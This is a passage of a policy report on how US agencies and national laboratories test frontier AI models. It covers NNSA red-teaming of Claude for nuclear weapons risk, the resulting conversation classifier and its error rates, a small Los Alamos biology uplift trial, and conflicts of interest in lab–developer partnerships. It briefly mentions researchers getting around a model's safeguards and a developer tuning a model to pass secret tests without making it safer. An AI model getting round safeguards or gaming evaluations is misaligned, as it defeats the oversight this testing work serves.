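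Neither Axios nor Anthropic says whether the NNSA had a version of the model without safeguards. If the NNSA had only the finished product, a refusal could mean either that the model didn't know the answer or that its safeguards worked.

Anthropic says NNSA staff did the red teaming, which tested whether people could misuse Claude to develop weapons. It says national laboratories took part in the work that followed, but doesn't name them. The contractors who run the laboratories may therefore have had a smaller role in the original tests than their expertise would suggest.

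The NNSA hasn't published its questions or its grading rules. A useful grade would have to cover at least whether an answer is correct and how much it adds to what a reader could find in a library. A correct account of how a reactor works would add almost nothing, while a hint too vague to score well for correctness might still add a lot by steering an expert away from a common mistake. Judging how much an answer adds takes experience of how weapons programs succeed and fail, so two cleared experts could reasonably disagree.

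Finally, the NNSA reports its findings to the developer. Most of the engineers who could fix a model have no clearance, so the NNSA has to give them a less detailed version they can lawfully read, such as a general verdict or a list of topics to block. An engineer who learns only that some answers in one area were too helpful has to guess which ones, and may block far more than necessary.

Anthropic has not publicly disclosed the pilot's findings, including whether Claude ever gave the NNSA a dangerous answer, citing the sensitivity of the tests. It told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests.

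### The classifier that came out of the tests

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons rather than energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. The staff used the list to build a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025.

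Because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples supplied by the NNSA. There were more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were correct. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

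In Anthropic's preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Its only errors were missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been harmful. A test of 300 prompts, for example, would have included about 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 80 benign ones.

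Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of benign conversations would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of the 80. Even a lower rate would matter in real use, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear topics has a harmless reason. If 20 of 100,000 such conversations were dangerous, a classifier that caught 19 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

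The detection rate may also be inflated. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing. If it repeatedly adjusted the classifier against the same prompts, the final score would overstate how well the classifier handles new ones.

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It did raise false alarms there when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, flagging some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know it was running.

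The red teamers' experience is the better evidence, because nobody had designed their prompts to suit the classifier. But Anthropic hasn't said how many of those prompts the classifier missed, and it has published no error rates for real traffic. Misses in real traffic are hard to measure, because a dangerous conversation that the classifier passes looks like any other.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the whole effort "security theater." Khlaaf argues on the institute's website that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

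Khlaaf is probably right that Claude can't recite a secret document it has never seen. The argument is weaker if a model can combine public facts into something useful, the possibility the "born secret" rule was written to cover. A model could also help a weapons program with tedious or difficult work that isn't secret. Only the NNSA knows whether Claude did either in its tests, and it could answer much of Khlaaf's criticism by publishing a one-line verdict.

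The classifier can't settle the matter, because it classifies conversations by topic and doesn't check whether Claude's answers are correct. This is also why the NNSA could share the list it is based on. Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The forum releases material on AI and nuclear threats only after experts have reviewed it, according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, because a careless publication could reveal what is dangerous.

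### The 2026 order against Anthropic

In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Anthropic had refused to give the Defense Department unrestricted use of Claude because it wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use the model to fire weapons without human involvement or to conduct mass surveillance inside the United States. Neither the order nor the dispute behind it concerned the NNSA's tests.

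An NNSA spokesperson told the *Exchange Monitor* in March that the Energy Department was nonetheless reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The review covered more than testing, since *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026) reports that Claude was also available across the Livermore laboratory. Neither the department nor Anthropic appears to have announced what happened to the nuclear work. Anthropic lists the classifier among its "past projects" with the department, but that may simply mean the two had finished building it.

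An order to stop buying a company's products makes sense as a sanction, but if it also stops the government from testing them, the government loses its best way of learning whether a model still available to the public is dangerous. An exemption for safety tests would avoid this only if the company kept voluntarily supplying its models to a government that had just blacklisted it.

### Who leads which tests

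The NNSA began testing Claude before the government had decided which agency should test what. The Energy and Commerce departments divided the work in August 2024, in the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding*.

| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy leads | Energy leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads, Energy also tests | Energy tests |
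| Cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of human control | Commerce leads | No agency named |

The June 2026 order on classified cyber tests has since filled part of the gap in the last row. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for those tests in August, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

Commerce also leads negotiations with AI companies for access to their models on behalf of both departments, so a company doesn't have to make the same arrangements twice. But a dispute between a company and Commerce could delay Energy's nuclear tests, unless the NNSA has its own arrangement with the company, as it did with Anthropic. Laboratory staff take part at the direction of the Energy Department or the NNSA, so the sponsor decides what they test, as it does elsewhere.

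The Department of Energy will brief Commerce Department staff on classified findings only "as necessary and appropriate," and only if they have clearances and a need to know. CAISI, the Commerce unit that tests AI models and deals with developers, may therefore have to discuss a model's safeguards with a company without knowing exactly what the NNSA found.

The memorandum runs for five years, until August 2029, but it creates no legal obligations and provides no money. Either department can leave with 30 days' notice. In January 2025, Trump revoked the executive order behind some of the work, and the AI Safety Institute, which the memorandum names as a partner, has since become CAISI. Neither change ends the agreement, whose legal authority comes from statutes. The Energy Department's undated page on AI describes much the same division of work in the present tense, with the NNSA leading on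 nuclear risk and the department coordinating with other agencies on chemical and biological threats. The memorandum is still formally in force, but how closely the departments follow it is uncertain.

In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The institute chaired it, and the other members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). Ten national laboratories took part, including Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and Oak Ridge. The members were to develop new evaluation methods, assess risks jointly and hold red-team exercises together.

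Such a group could be useful because some dangers fall under more than one agency. For example, testing whether a model could help someone steal radioactive material by hacking a storage site requires experts on both computers and radiation. The founding announcement set no end date and no schedule for publishing results, and it is unclear whether the taskforce still meets under CAISI.

### An open experiment at Los Alamos

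Los Alamos tested whether a chatbot gives novices practical skill in a biology laboratory, and outsiders can examine the test. Biologists call the improvement that a model brings to a person's performance "uplift." Many people can read instructions for a biological procedure and still fail to carry it out, so a model that scores well on written questions may add little real danger.

Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced the study in July 2024. OpenAI said at the time that the laboratory's new group for assessing AI risks would lead the work. According to the laboratory, the researchers originally planned to test GPT-4o, which could see and speak, with experts as the participants. In early trials, volunteers found the video and voice distracting, and the model kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to a text model, ChatGPT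 o1, which seemed to solve the button problem. They also switched to participants with no laboratory experience.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the final version. The researchers recruited ten laboratory employees and randomly split them into two groups of five. One group could use ChatGPT and the internet, while the other could use the internet but no AI. Each person worked alone for about three days to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a common and harmless task. Anyone who failed could try once more. A chemical analysis then showed whether the bacteria had made the precursor.

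| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but by only one or two people. If ChatGPT had made no difference, and four of the ten people would have succeeded at the first attempt either way, a random split would still have put three or four of them in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistical significance and call the results "consistent with" uplift.

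The laboratory's publicity was less careful. Five months before the paper came out, Los Alamos announced in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors." It did not mention that the study had ten participants or that the results were not statistically significant.

Two other features of the design would tend to hide a difference between the groups. Most people without AI eventually finished the task, which left little room for ChatGPT to improve on their results. Experts also gave brief guidance to participants who were stuck, so human help may have contributed to some of the successes in both groups.

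Some of the most useful findings were observations, such as users' complaints that o1's answers were too long and slowed them down. Another was the early model's confusion about equipment, which suggested a possible safeguard. A developer could make its models refuse to give novices specific instructions for operating certain machines.

Los Alamos paid for the study from its internal research program. OpenAI supplied the models, and two of its employees gave technical help. This involvement is modest by the field's standards, but OpenAI's models also run on a Los Alamos supercomputer, as Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January of that year.

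A later, larger trial of novices in a biology laboratory, reported in activesite's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, also found no large effect, with signs of modest help on some tasks. Many experts had expected more. Neither trial is a good guide to the models of late 2026, because such experiments take months and developers release new models more quickly. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore suggest running a few large trials to find out exactly where AI helps, then developing quick tests of those points that anyone can run on each new model.

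Developers' own tests have since advanced. In June 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5, a far more capable model than o1. In one trial, graded by outside experts, seven chemists used a version of the model with its safeguards removed and three had only the internet. Another trial had five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. Anthropic decided to treat the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

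Anthropic's willingness to publish such an unflattering result about its own product weakens the case for leaving chemical and biological tests to government laboratories. The laboratories can still add classified knowledge of real weapons programs and graders who don't work for the company. Anthropic hired its outside graders, ran most of the tests itself and made the final decision.

### Grading that outsiders can't check

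The NNSA has decisive advantages over private evaluators in testing AI models on nuclear questions. Without weapons data, even a private evaluator with excellent AI researchers could test whether a model refuses alarming questions, but not whether its answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon.

Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't find mistakes in them. Readers of the Los Alamos study can see that the task was too easy and that experts helped the participants, because the researchers published each person's results. If the NNSA's questions were too easy, or its testers gave up after the first refusal, a developer would receive a reassuring result and couldn't discover the flaw. If a grader marked textbook physics as dangerous, the developer could end up blocking questions from nuclear engineering students. It couldn't object that the information was in a textbook, because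 it wouldn't know which answer had been marked.

Graders who work for a weapons agency probably lean toward caution, because they would be blamed if a model leaked a secret but not if it refused a student's harmless question. This bias is less troubling than a bias toward approval, but it gives a developer that suspects it a reason to discount the NNSA's warnings.

Part of the grading could be checked without revealing secrets. Livermore and Los Alamos both design nuclear weapons, so each could grade the same 200 answers without seeing the other's marks. If they agreed on 180, the NNSA could publish the 90% agreement rate, along with the number of questions and the version of the model. A low rate would be a reason for developers not to rely on a single laboratory's verdict. Even a high rate would be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seemed, because both laboratories answer to the NNSA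 and could miss the same things.

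## When laboratories use and test the same companies' models

The laboratories that help the government look for dangers in frontier models also use those models for research. Livermore built Stormbreaker, which tests language models for the energy industry. According to FedScoop, Anthropic made Claude available to Livermore's entire staff after a pilot. The laboratory employs nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers. If Livermore found a serious fault in Claude, it would be reporting on a tool its own scientists use.

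### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and said it would do so with Microsoft. Los Alamos then moved the machine to a classified network. By late August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), and researchers at Livermore and Sandia could use it too. Their planned work included studying how plutonium ages.

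The government supplied the computer, but NNSA (2025) announced the deployment without giving a price or saying who paid for the models. OpenAI gained political goodwill. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reports that the company presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the Trump administration. OpenAI can also tell other agencies that the nuclear weapons laboratories use its models on secret work.

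The NNSA and Los Alamos both mention earlier projects with OpenAI on AI safety, but neither describes a safety test that o3 had to pass before it went onto the classified network. The laboratory may have run one privately. Having o3 on Venado could make testing easier, because cleared scientists can ask it questions they could not type into the public version. It is not publicly known whether anyone uses it that way.

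### The 1,000-scientist session

On February 28, 2025, scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own fields. OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* reports 1,500 scientists, more than 4,000 research questions and more than 20,000 prompts. The Hill's *Energy Department scientists participate in 'AI Jam' with OpenAI, Anthropic* reports nearly 1,000 attendees. By OpenAI's figures, scientists averaged about five prompts per question, which is enough to notice an obvious mistake but not to find a model's limits.

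Argonne National Laboratory, one of the nine, required participants to record and review their prompts and the models' outputs, according to its *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025). Participants could bring in other AI models for comparison if they added the full record of those runs. A second scientist could use these records to check whether an answer was right.

Accounts differ on who ran the event. The Hill says OpenAI organized it, while OpenAI's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) describes a joint effort with the laboratories. Plata and Yazak's *It's Time to Jam* says the Energy Department launched it in cooperation with OpenAI. This matters because an organizer can influence which models and tasks a test includes. It is also unclear who paid for access to the models, though the laboratories presumably paid their scientists for the day.

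OpenAI got expert criticism that would have been expensive to buy. If 1,500 scientists each worked for eight hours, they supplied 12,000 hours, or between six and seven staff-years, the unit the Defense Department uses to ration its centers' work. OpenAI says the feedback was meant to inform its future systems. Anthropic got a trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the week it launched the model. The companies also got publicity. A photograph from Oak Ridge National Laboratory shows Energy Secretary Chris Wright meeting participants there alongside OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman.

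The session mainly tested how useful the models were. Argonne National Laboratory's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* describes the aim as learning how reasoning models might affect science and national security, and especially how they might speed up discoveries. A chemist who asks for help with a catalyst learns whether the model is competent at chemistry, but not whether it would help a stranger make a nerve agent.

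### The Genesis Mission agreements

The Genesis Mission is the Energy Department's program to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. A month later, the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The department's partners therefore include several developers whose models it might need to test for nuclear dangers.

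The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which commit the parties to little. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information, with specific projects left to later agreements.

By July 2026 the program's partners had committed more than $800 million in computing, credits, access to models, expertise and direct funding, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The department didn't say how much of this was cash or how much came from each company. Congress had separately given the department $150 million for AI work by the laboratories and industry.

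Businesses supply a small share of FFRDCs' research funding. This is only partly reassuring, because a laboratory could come to depend on a developer's computing credits while receiving almost no research money from it.

The companies expect to learn from the laboratories. Anthropic offers them Claude and a team of engineers, and plans to use what it learns to develop its tools. The department's announcement of the 24 agreements doesn't mention safety testing, and the only safety project in Anthropic's announcement is the nuclear classifier.

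### Money, access and enthusiasm

A laboratory that pays to use a developer's models has little financial reason to go easy on them in testing. Livermore gains nothing when Anthropic sells more subscriptions, and a customer has good reason to want faults found. The conflict is more serious when the developer donates to the laboratory. A laboratory that runs its simulations on donated credits could lose them after a bad report, which is close to what procurement lawyers call impaired objectivity.

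Control over access to its models gives a developer influence over a laboratory, even if neither pays the other. If the developer withheld its next model, the laboratory could lose a research tool as well as the chance to test it. The copy of o3 installed on Venado is harder to withdraw than a model that scientists reach over the internet, but o3 is now well behind the best models, and Los Alamos would need OpenAI's cooperation to get a newer one.

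The government can also cut off access. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the ban forced it to take both down for all users, and it began restoring them on June 30, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic said the government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

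Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider, so this is a case of a business partner finding and reporting a serious fault. Scientists at a laboratory that found a similar fault would know from this case that they might lose their own research tool for weeks if they reported it.

Enthusiasm for AI is harder to control, because it doesn't depend on a payment or a contract. When Los Alamos announced the Venado deal, Jason Pruet, the director of its National Security AI Office, said AI had "sparked a new era of scientific progress." Pruet may be right, but people who believe this could see a delay for safety testing as holding back science.

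Enthusiasm for a model can bias some tests in the developer's favor and others against it. Someone who overrates a model's abilities may also overrate its dangers, as Los Alamos arguably did when it publicized its ten-person biology trial, but might underrate the risk that the model will mislead a colleague. A test of reliability is therefore more likely to be too favorable than a test of whether the model can explain how to make a weapon.

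There appears to be no public case of a laboratory softening a finding about a partner's model, but this is only weak reassurance because the laboratories publish so few findings about named commercial models. Access and enthusiasm are probably greater risks to impartial testing than money, and the conflict-of-interest rules do less to limit them.

### What users notice, and who does the testing

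The laboratories' best defense is that people who use a model every day notice faults that a visiting tester would miss. At Brookhaven, Paul Baity had used ChatGPT to write small programs before the 2025 session and found it good at this, except that it "sometimes makes mistakes." A physicist who knows roughly what a calculation should produce can spot an error even when the program runs without crashing. Regular users also know how to phrase a request, so they are less likely to mistake the effect of a badly worded question for a limit of the model.

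This defense works better for reliability than for misuse, because ordinary scientists don't routinely try to get past a model's safeguards. Users can also get so used to a fault that they work around it without telling anyone. A laboratory would need a routine for collecting their complaints and passing them to its testers.

Another defense is that different offices handle promotion and testing. The two are partly separate at the top of the department. The under secretary for science directs the Genesis Mission, while the NNSA, which has its own administrator, leads the nuclear tests. NNSA staff also red-teamed Claude, starting in 2024.

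At lower levels, the separation is less clear. The Genesis consortium includes all 17 national laboratories and five NNSA plants and sites, and the NNSA promoted the Venado deployment. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page since updated, promotes the Genesis Mission and lists adversarial testing among the department's AI work. The same department therefore promotes the mission and tests AI, although different people may do each job.

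Los Alamos has had a group for assessing AI risks since 2024, but it is unclear whether that group reports to the office whose director helped announce the Venado deal. No public document appears to require any of the laboratories to separate testers from partnership staff. A convincing separation would bar testers from working on the partnerships and require someone uninvolved in the partnerships to approve the findings. Even then, the energy secretary would be responsible for both the partnerships and the testing.

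### The security criticism

Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, makes a different criticism in CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. He supports the partnerships but argues that they give hackers more ways in. The laboratories keep their classified weapons systems on isolated networks, but much of the related work happens in less restricted places, such as shared cloud services. As the laboratories improve their defenses, attackers have more reason to target a partner with weaker ones.

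Wentz also warns of escalation. If a foreign group broke into a shared system to steal a company's AI model, US officials might mistake the break-in for spying on nuclear weapons and respond far more forcefully than they would to commercial theft. Wentz acknowledges that the risk of such a response could deter some attackers. The essay recommends treating frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, checking the identity of anyone who uses laboratory data, and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

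The escalation argument is speculative, and Wentz cites no case of an attacker reaching a laboratory through an AI partner. The criticism is about cybersecurity rather than biased judgment, but it also applies to testing. A laboratory that tests models for danger may hold a version without safeguards and a record of the questions that drew harmful answers, both of which a thief would want. Keeping these materials on systems that the research partnerships don't use would reduce the risk and help keep testers apart from promoters.

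### What the Anthropic dispute did to testing

In February 2026 the president ordered the government to stop using technology from Anthropic, one of the developers whose models it had been testing. Defense Secretary Hegseth also declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with it, Salem reports. Read literally, the ban covered MITRE and the other operators of the Defense Department's centers. A center that paid for access to Claude to test it might have broken the ban.

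Anthropic sued on March 9. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names the Energy Department as a defendant, but also cites the company's 2024 work with the department on testing a model in a top-secret environment as evidence that the government had trusted Anthropic. A developer can therefore benefit from taking part in tests even when the results stay secret. The complaint describes several agencies as already carrying out the president's order, including the Treasury, which had announced it was ending all use of Claude. It does not list the Energy Department among them, although FedScoop listed the department's laboratories among the bodies that might be removing Anthropic's products.

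On March 26 a federal judge paused the government-wide ban but put the ruling on hold for seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Federal judge rules War Department's designation of Anthropic* reports that a district court later ruled against the supply-chain designation as well. The rulings concerned whether the government could blacklist the company. Safety tests are voluntary, so winning in court wouldn't by itself restart them.

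The public record, including Anthropic's later safety reports, doesn't show whether the NNSA stopped testing Claude, carried on, or stopped and later resumed. For chemical and biological dangers, Anthropic describes work on Mythos 5 with private organizations such as Deloitte and SecureBio, and similar work on its successor, Mythos 5.1. Classified nuclear tests would be separate, and the NNSA might not let Anthropic mention them.

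The Energy Department's review of its dealings with Anthropic would have covered chatbot subscriptions as well as safety tests, so a laboratory that got both through the same agreement could have lost both. The dispute also reversed the usual pressure on testers. While the administration was publicly attacking Anthropic, a laboratory might have found it easier to report a fault in Claude than in a model from OpenAI, which had just agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network. If the NNSA had published a harsh evaluation of Claude that month, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether it reflected a real danger or the administration's hostility.

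## Contractor staff: pay, expertise and dependence

The laboratories that use and test developers' models also compete with those developers for staff. Federal agencies compete on worse terms than the laboratories do. Besides slow hiring rules, the Federation of American Scientists cites researchers' shares in private companies, which complicate taking a government job.

CAISI has partly gotten around the first problem. It advertised a research job under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip much of the usual competition between applicants. NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* gives a "severe shortage of candidates" as the reason. An FFRDC avoids both problems, since its operator hires under its own rules and the criminal law on officials' financial interests generally doesn't cover its staff.

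Security clearances are another reason to use a contractor. MITRE gives a new AI security engineer up to a year to get a top-secret clearance with a polygraph, according to ClearanceJobs. For a higher-grade job, MITRE requires that clearance from the start. An agency that needs a classified test next month can order it from a center that already has cleared engineers, rather than wait a year for a new employee to get a clearance.

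Contractors can also provide continuity when officials change. One director of CAISI held the job for three months, according to CyberScoop's *CAISI*. If the same engineers at a center test models under successive directors and administrations, they can keep their methods consistent and compare new results with old ones, as long as their funding continues.

### What testers could earn elsewhere

Recent job advertisements show how much pay differs. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) is for the CAISI team that evaluates frontier models. MITRE's *Senior Adversarial AI Engineer* is for a department that does AI red teaming. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *AI/ML Engineer for Multidisciplinary Engineering Design* is for design work rather than testing, but it indicates what the laboratory pays AI engineers.

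The AI developer Anthropic offers the same salary range for two jobs that include building evaluations, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* and *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's offer for a head of preparedness, who would work on reducing harms from its technology.

| Employer | Job | Advertised annual salary |
|---|---|---|
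| CAISI | Frontier model assessment | $121,785–$197,200 |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | AI engineer | $116,400–$182,200 |
| MITRE | AI security engineer | $121,600–$182,400 |
| MITRE | Senior adversarial AI engineer | $143,600–$215,400 |
| MITRE | Higher-grade AI job, clearance required | $174,000–$261,000 |
| Anthropic | Frontier red team | $320,000–$850,000 |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | $555,000 plus shares |

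Contractors pay only slightly more than the government. The top of MITRE's senior pay range is 9% above the top of CAISI's, which is also the 2026 pay ceiling for most civil servants. Lincoln Laboratory's range ends below that ceiling. Anthropic's lowest pay figure is $59,000 above MITRE's highest.

The gap is wider for the most experienced people. The Federation of American Scientists says new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the civil-service ceiling in total compensation, and senior researchers five times or more. At the 2026 ceiling, that would be about $394,000 for new PhDs and about $986,000 or more for senior researchers.

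An FFRDC therefore has to attract people with something other than money. The federation argues that a new center could offer the freedom to work on important problems and publish the results, and notes that many top industry researchers have sought university jobs at much lower salaries. The argument is stronger for open research than for classified testing, where researchers may never be able to publish their best work.

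### Who may advise and who must decide

Contract testers may advise the government but not make decisions for it. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines an inherently governmental function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. These functions include committing the government to a course of action, by contract or by order, but normally exclude gathering information and giving officials recommendations.

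Suppose an agency wants to buy a language model for its chemists. A center finds that 12 of 20 volunteers with the model can plan a workable route to a dangerous chemical, compared with 5 of 20 without it. The center may report these figures, explain how uncertain they are and recommend against the purchase, but only a contracting officer may turn down the vendor. The officer also has to weigh matters the center didn't test, such as how badly the chemists need the model and whether the vendor could block the dangerous answers.

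The developer normally decides whether to release a model publicly, and no federal law requires general approval beforehand. An official can ask the developer to wait or use some other legal power, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. A center could supply evidence for such an order but couldn't issue it.

The distinction is less clear if a test score determines the decision. Suppose the official announces in advance that the agency will refuse any model if more than half the volunteers succeed when using it. The official has set the policy, but the center chose the task, the volunteers and the definition of a workable plan. A slightly harder task might have produced 9 successes instead of 12. White House guidance from 2011 lets contractors use some discretion if officials set the limits and can override the result. An official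 who doesn't understand the test has little basis for overriding its result, so in practice the center may make the decision.

In weapons testing, the Institute for Defense Analyses long supplied expertise and analysis to the Pentagon's testing office, whose approval the law required before a weapon could go into full production, according to CBS News. The office lost many of the people who had helped it make good decisions when Defense Secretary Hegseth ended the institute's tasks in 2025, though it kept its approval authority.

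### Staff cuts in 2025 and 2026

Several operators and laboratories involved in AI testing have reduced their staff since early 2025.

| Institution | When | Reduction | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | Announced April 2025 | 442 people | Canceled contracts, less expected work, a move away from consulting |
| Sandia | June–October 2025 | 400 people | Budget pressures, rising costs, changing programs |
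| Software Engineering Institute | October 2025 | 75 people | Changing federal priorities, its finances as an FFRDC |
| National Laboratory of the Rockies | February 2026 | 134 people | Current and expected funding |

Before MITRE announced its layoffs, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, said it had canceled 11 MITRE contracts, which it valued at $28.5 million, with agencies including the IRS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. News reports had found numerous mistakes in DOGE's data, according to *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees* (JoJack, 2025).

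Mark Peters, MITRE's chief executive, said that some of the layoffs were in consulting work MITRE had drifted into over the years, according to Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025). He said MITRE was already returning to running FFRDCs and doing "hard engineering," and that the contract cancellations sped this up.

MITRE's revenue figures suggest that its civilian customers cut back most. Its civilian revenue fell 41%, from $807 million in Washington Technology's *2025 Top 100* (2025) to $475 million in the *2026 Top 100* (2026). Its defense revenue rose 9%, to $1.32 billion. If its AI testers shift to defense work as a result, civilian agencies could find it harder to get their help.

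The Software Engineering Institute lost 10% of its staff. Two months earlier, the president of Carnegie Mellon, which runs the institute, had described the university's finances as strong, according to Higher Ed Dive. A university's strong finances evidently don't guarantee jobs at its research center when federal funding falls short.

In Sandia's staff reduction, 300 people left voluntarily with severance pay and the laboratory let 100 temporary employees go, the journalist Lifke reported. Sandia described the voluntary program as a way to minimize forced departures. The laboratory still spent a record $5.2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia director says ‘our impact today is real’*. That was nearly $41 million, or 0.8%, more than the year before, an increase smaller than inflation. Research spending across all 41 FFRDCs grew more slowly, by 0.34%, according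 to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies, which attacks AI models in its cyber range, cut both research and operations jobs after layoffs the previous May, according to *DOE renewable lab slashes 134 jobs* (Marshall, 2026). In July 2025, the director of Lawrence Berkeley, another Energy Department laboratory, told roughly 3,800 employees that staff reductions were unavoidable, according to *‘Unavoidable’ layoffs coming to DOE lab* (Marshall, 2025).

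None of these institutions has said publicly how many AI testers it lost, and none has linked its cuts to an unwelcome test result. The pay gap gives testers a reason to leave for AI developers, but there appears to be no public count of how many have.

In the comparable field of nuclear weapons, GAO cites 2023 testimony that the laboratories' contractors had a limited pool of applicants for technically skilled jobs. FEDmanager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff* reports that staff turnover at these contractors rose above the overall federal rate, and that changes to pay and benefits faced long approval delays. A weapons laboratory's operator therefore can't always match a rival's offer quickly, even if it has the money.

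### Whether contract testers are harder to remove

Contract staff may be safer than federal officials when a new administration wants to clear out an agency. The NNSA's federal workforce fell by 236 people, or 11.9%, from a peak of 1,991 in early fiscal 2025 through the second quarter of fiscal 2026, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*. The Energy Department's nuclear cleanup office shrank by 33% between fiscal 2023 and 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *GAO*. Sandia, by comparison, planned a reduction of about 2%, and MITRE laid off between 4% and 5% of its staff.

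The comparison understates the contractors' staff losses, because the federal figures include people who retired or resigned and weren't replaced, while announced layoffs leave out most such departures. Sandia had 16,915 workers in fiscal 2024, according to the Albuquerque Journal, and about 15,500 in 2026, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Labor Negotiations* (2026). The two figures may count workers differently, but the gap is more than three times the announced reduction.

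Individual testers have less protection at a center than in the civil service. A career official can usually appeal a firing to an independent board, but a center's engineer normally has no such appeal if the sponsor stops funding a project and the operator has no other work. Although federal law forbids reprisals against contractor employees who report gross mismanagement or serious dangers to the public, an engineer would struggle to prove a reprisal if the sponsor had chosen to fund something else. A team of testers at a center is probably easier to remove than a government office, though the center as a whole is probably harder to purge.

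### Testers who might want a job with the developer

An engineer in the middle of MITRE's senior range earns about $180,000 and would earn at least 78% more on Anthropic's red team. A tester who hopes to make that move might hesitate to embarrass a future employer. But Anthropic looks for candidates who have found security weaknesses, so exposing a serious fault in Claude might instead greatly improve a tester's chances of being hired.

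A more likely problem is that testers who leave to join AI developers take their knowledge with them. An engineer who helped write a secret benchmark couldn't lawfully give a new employer the questions, but would still remember which dangers the government tests for and which it neglects. The developer could use that knowledge to prepare its next model for the test without making the model much safer.

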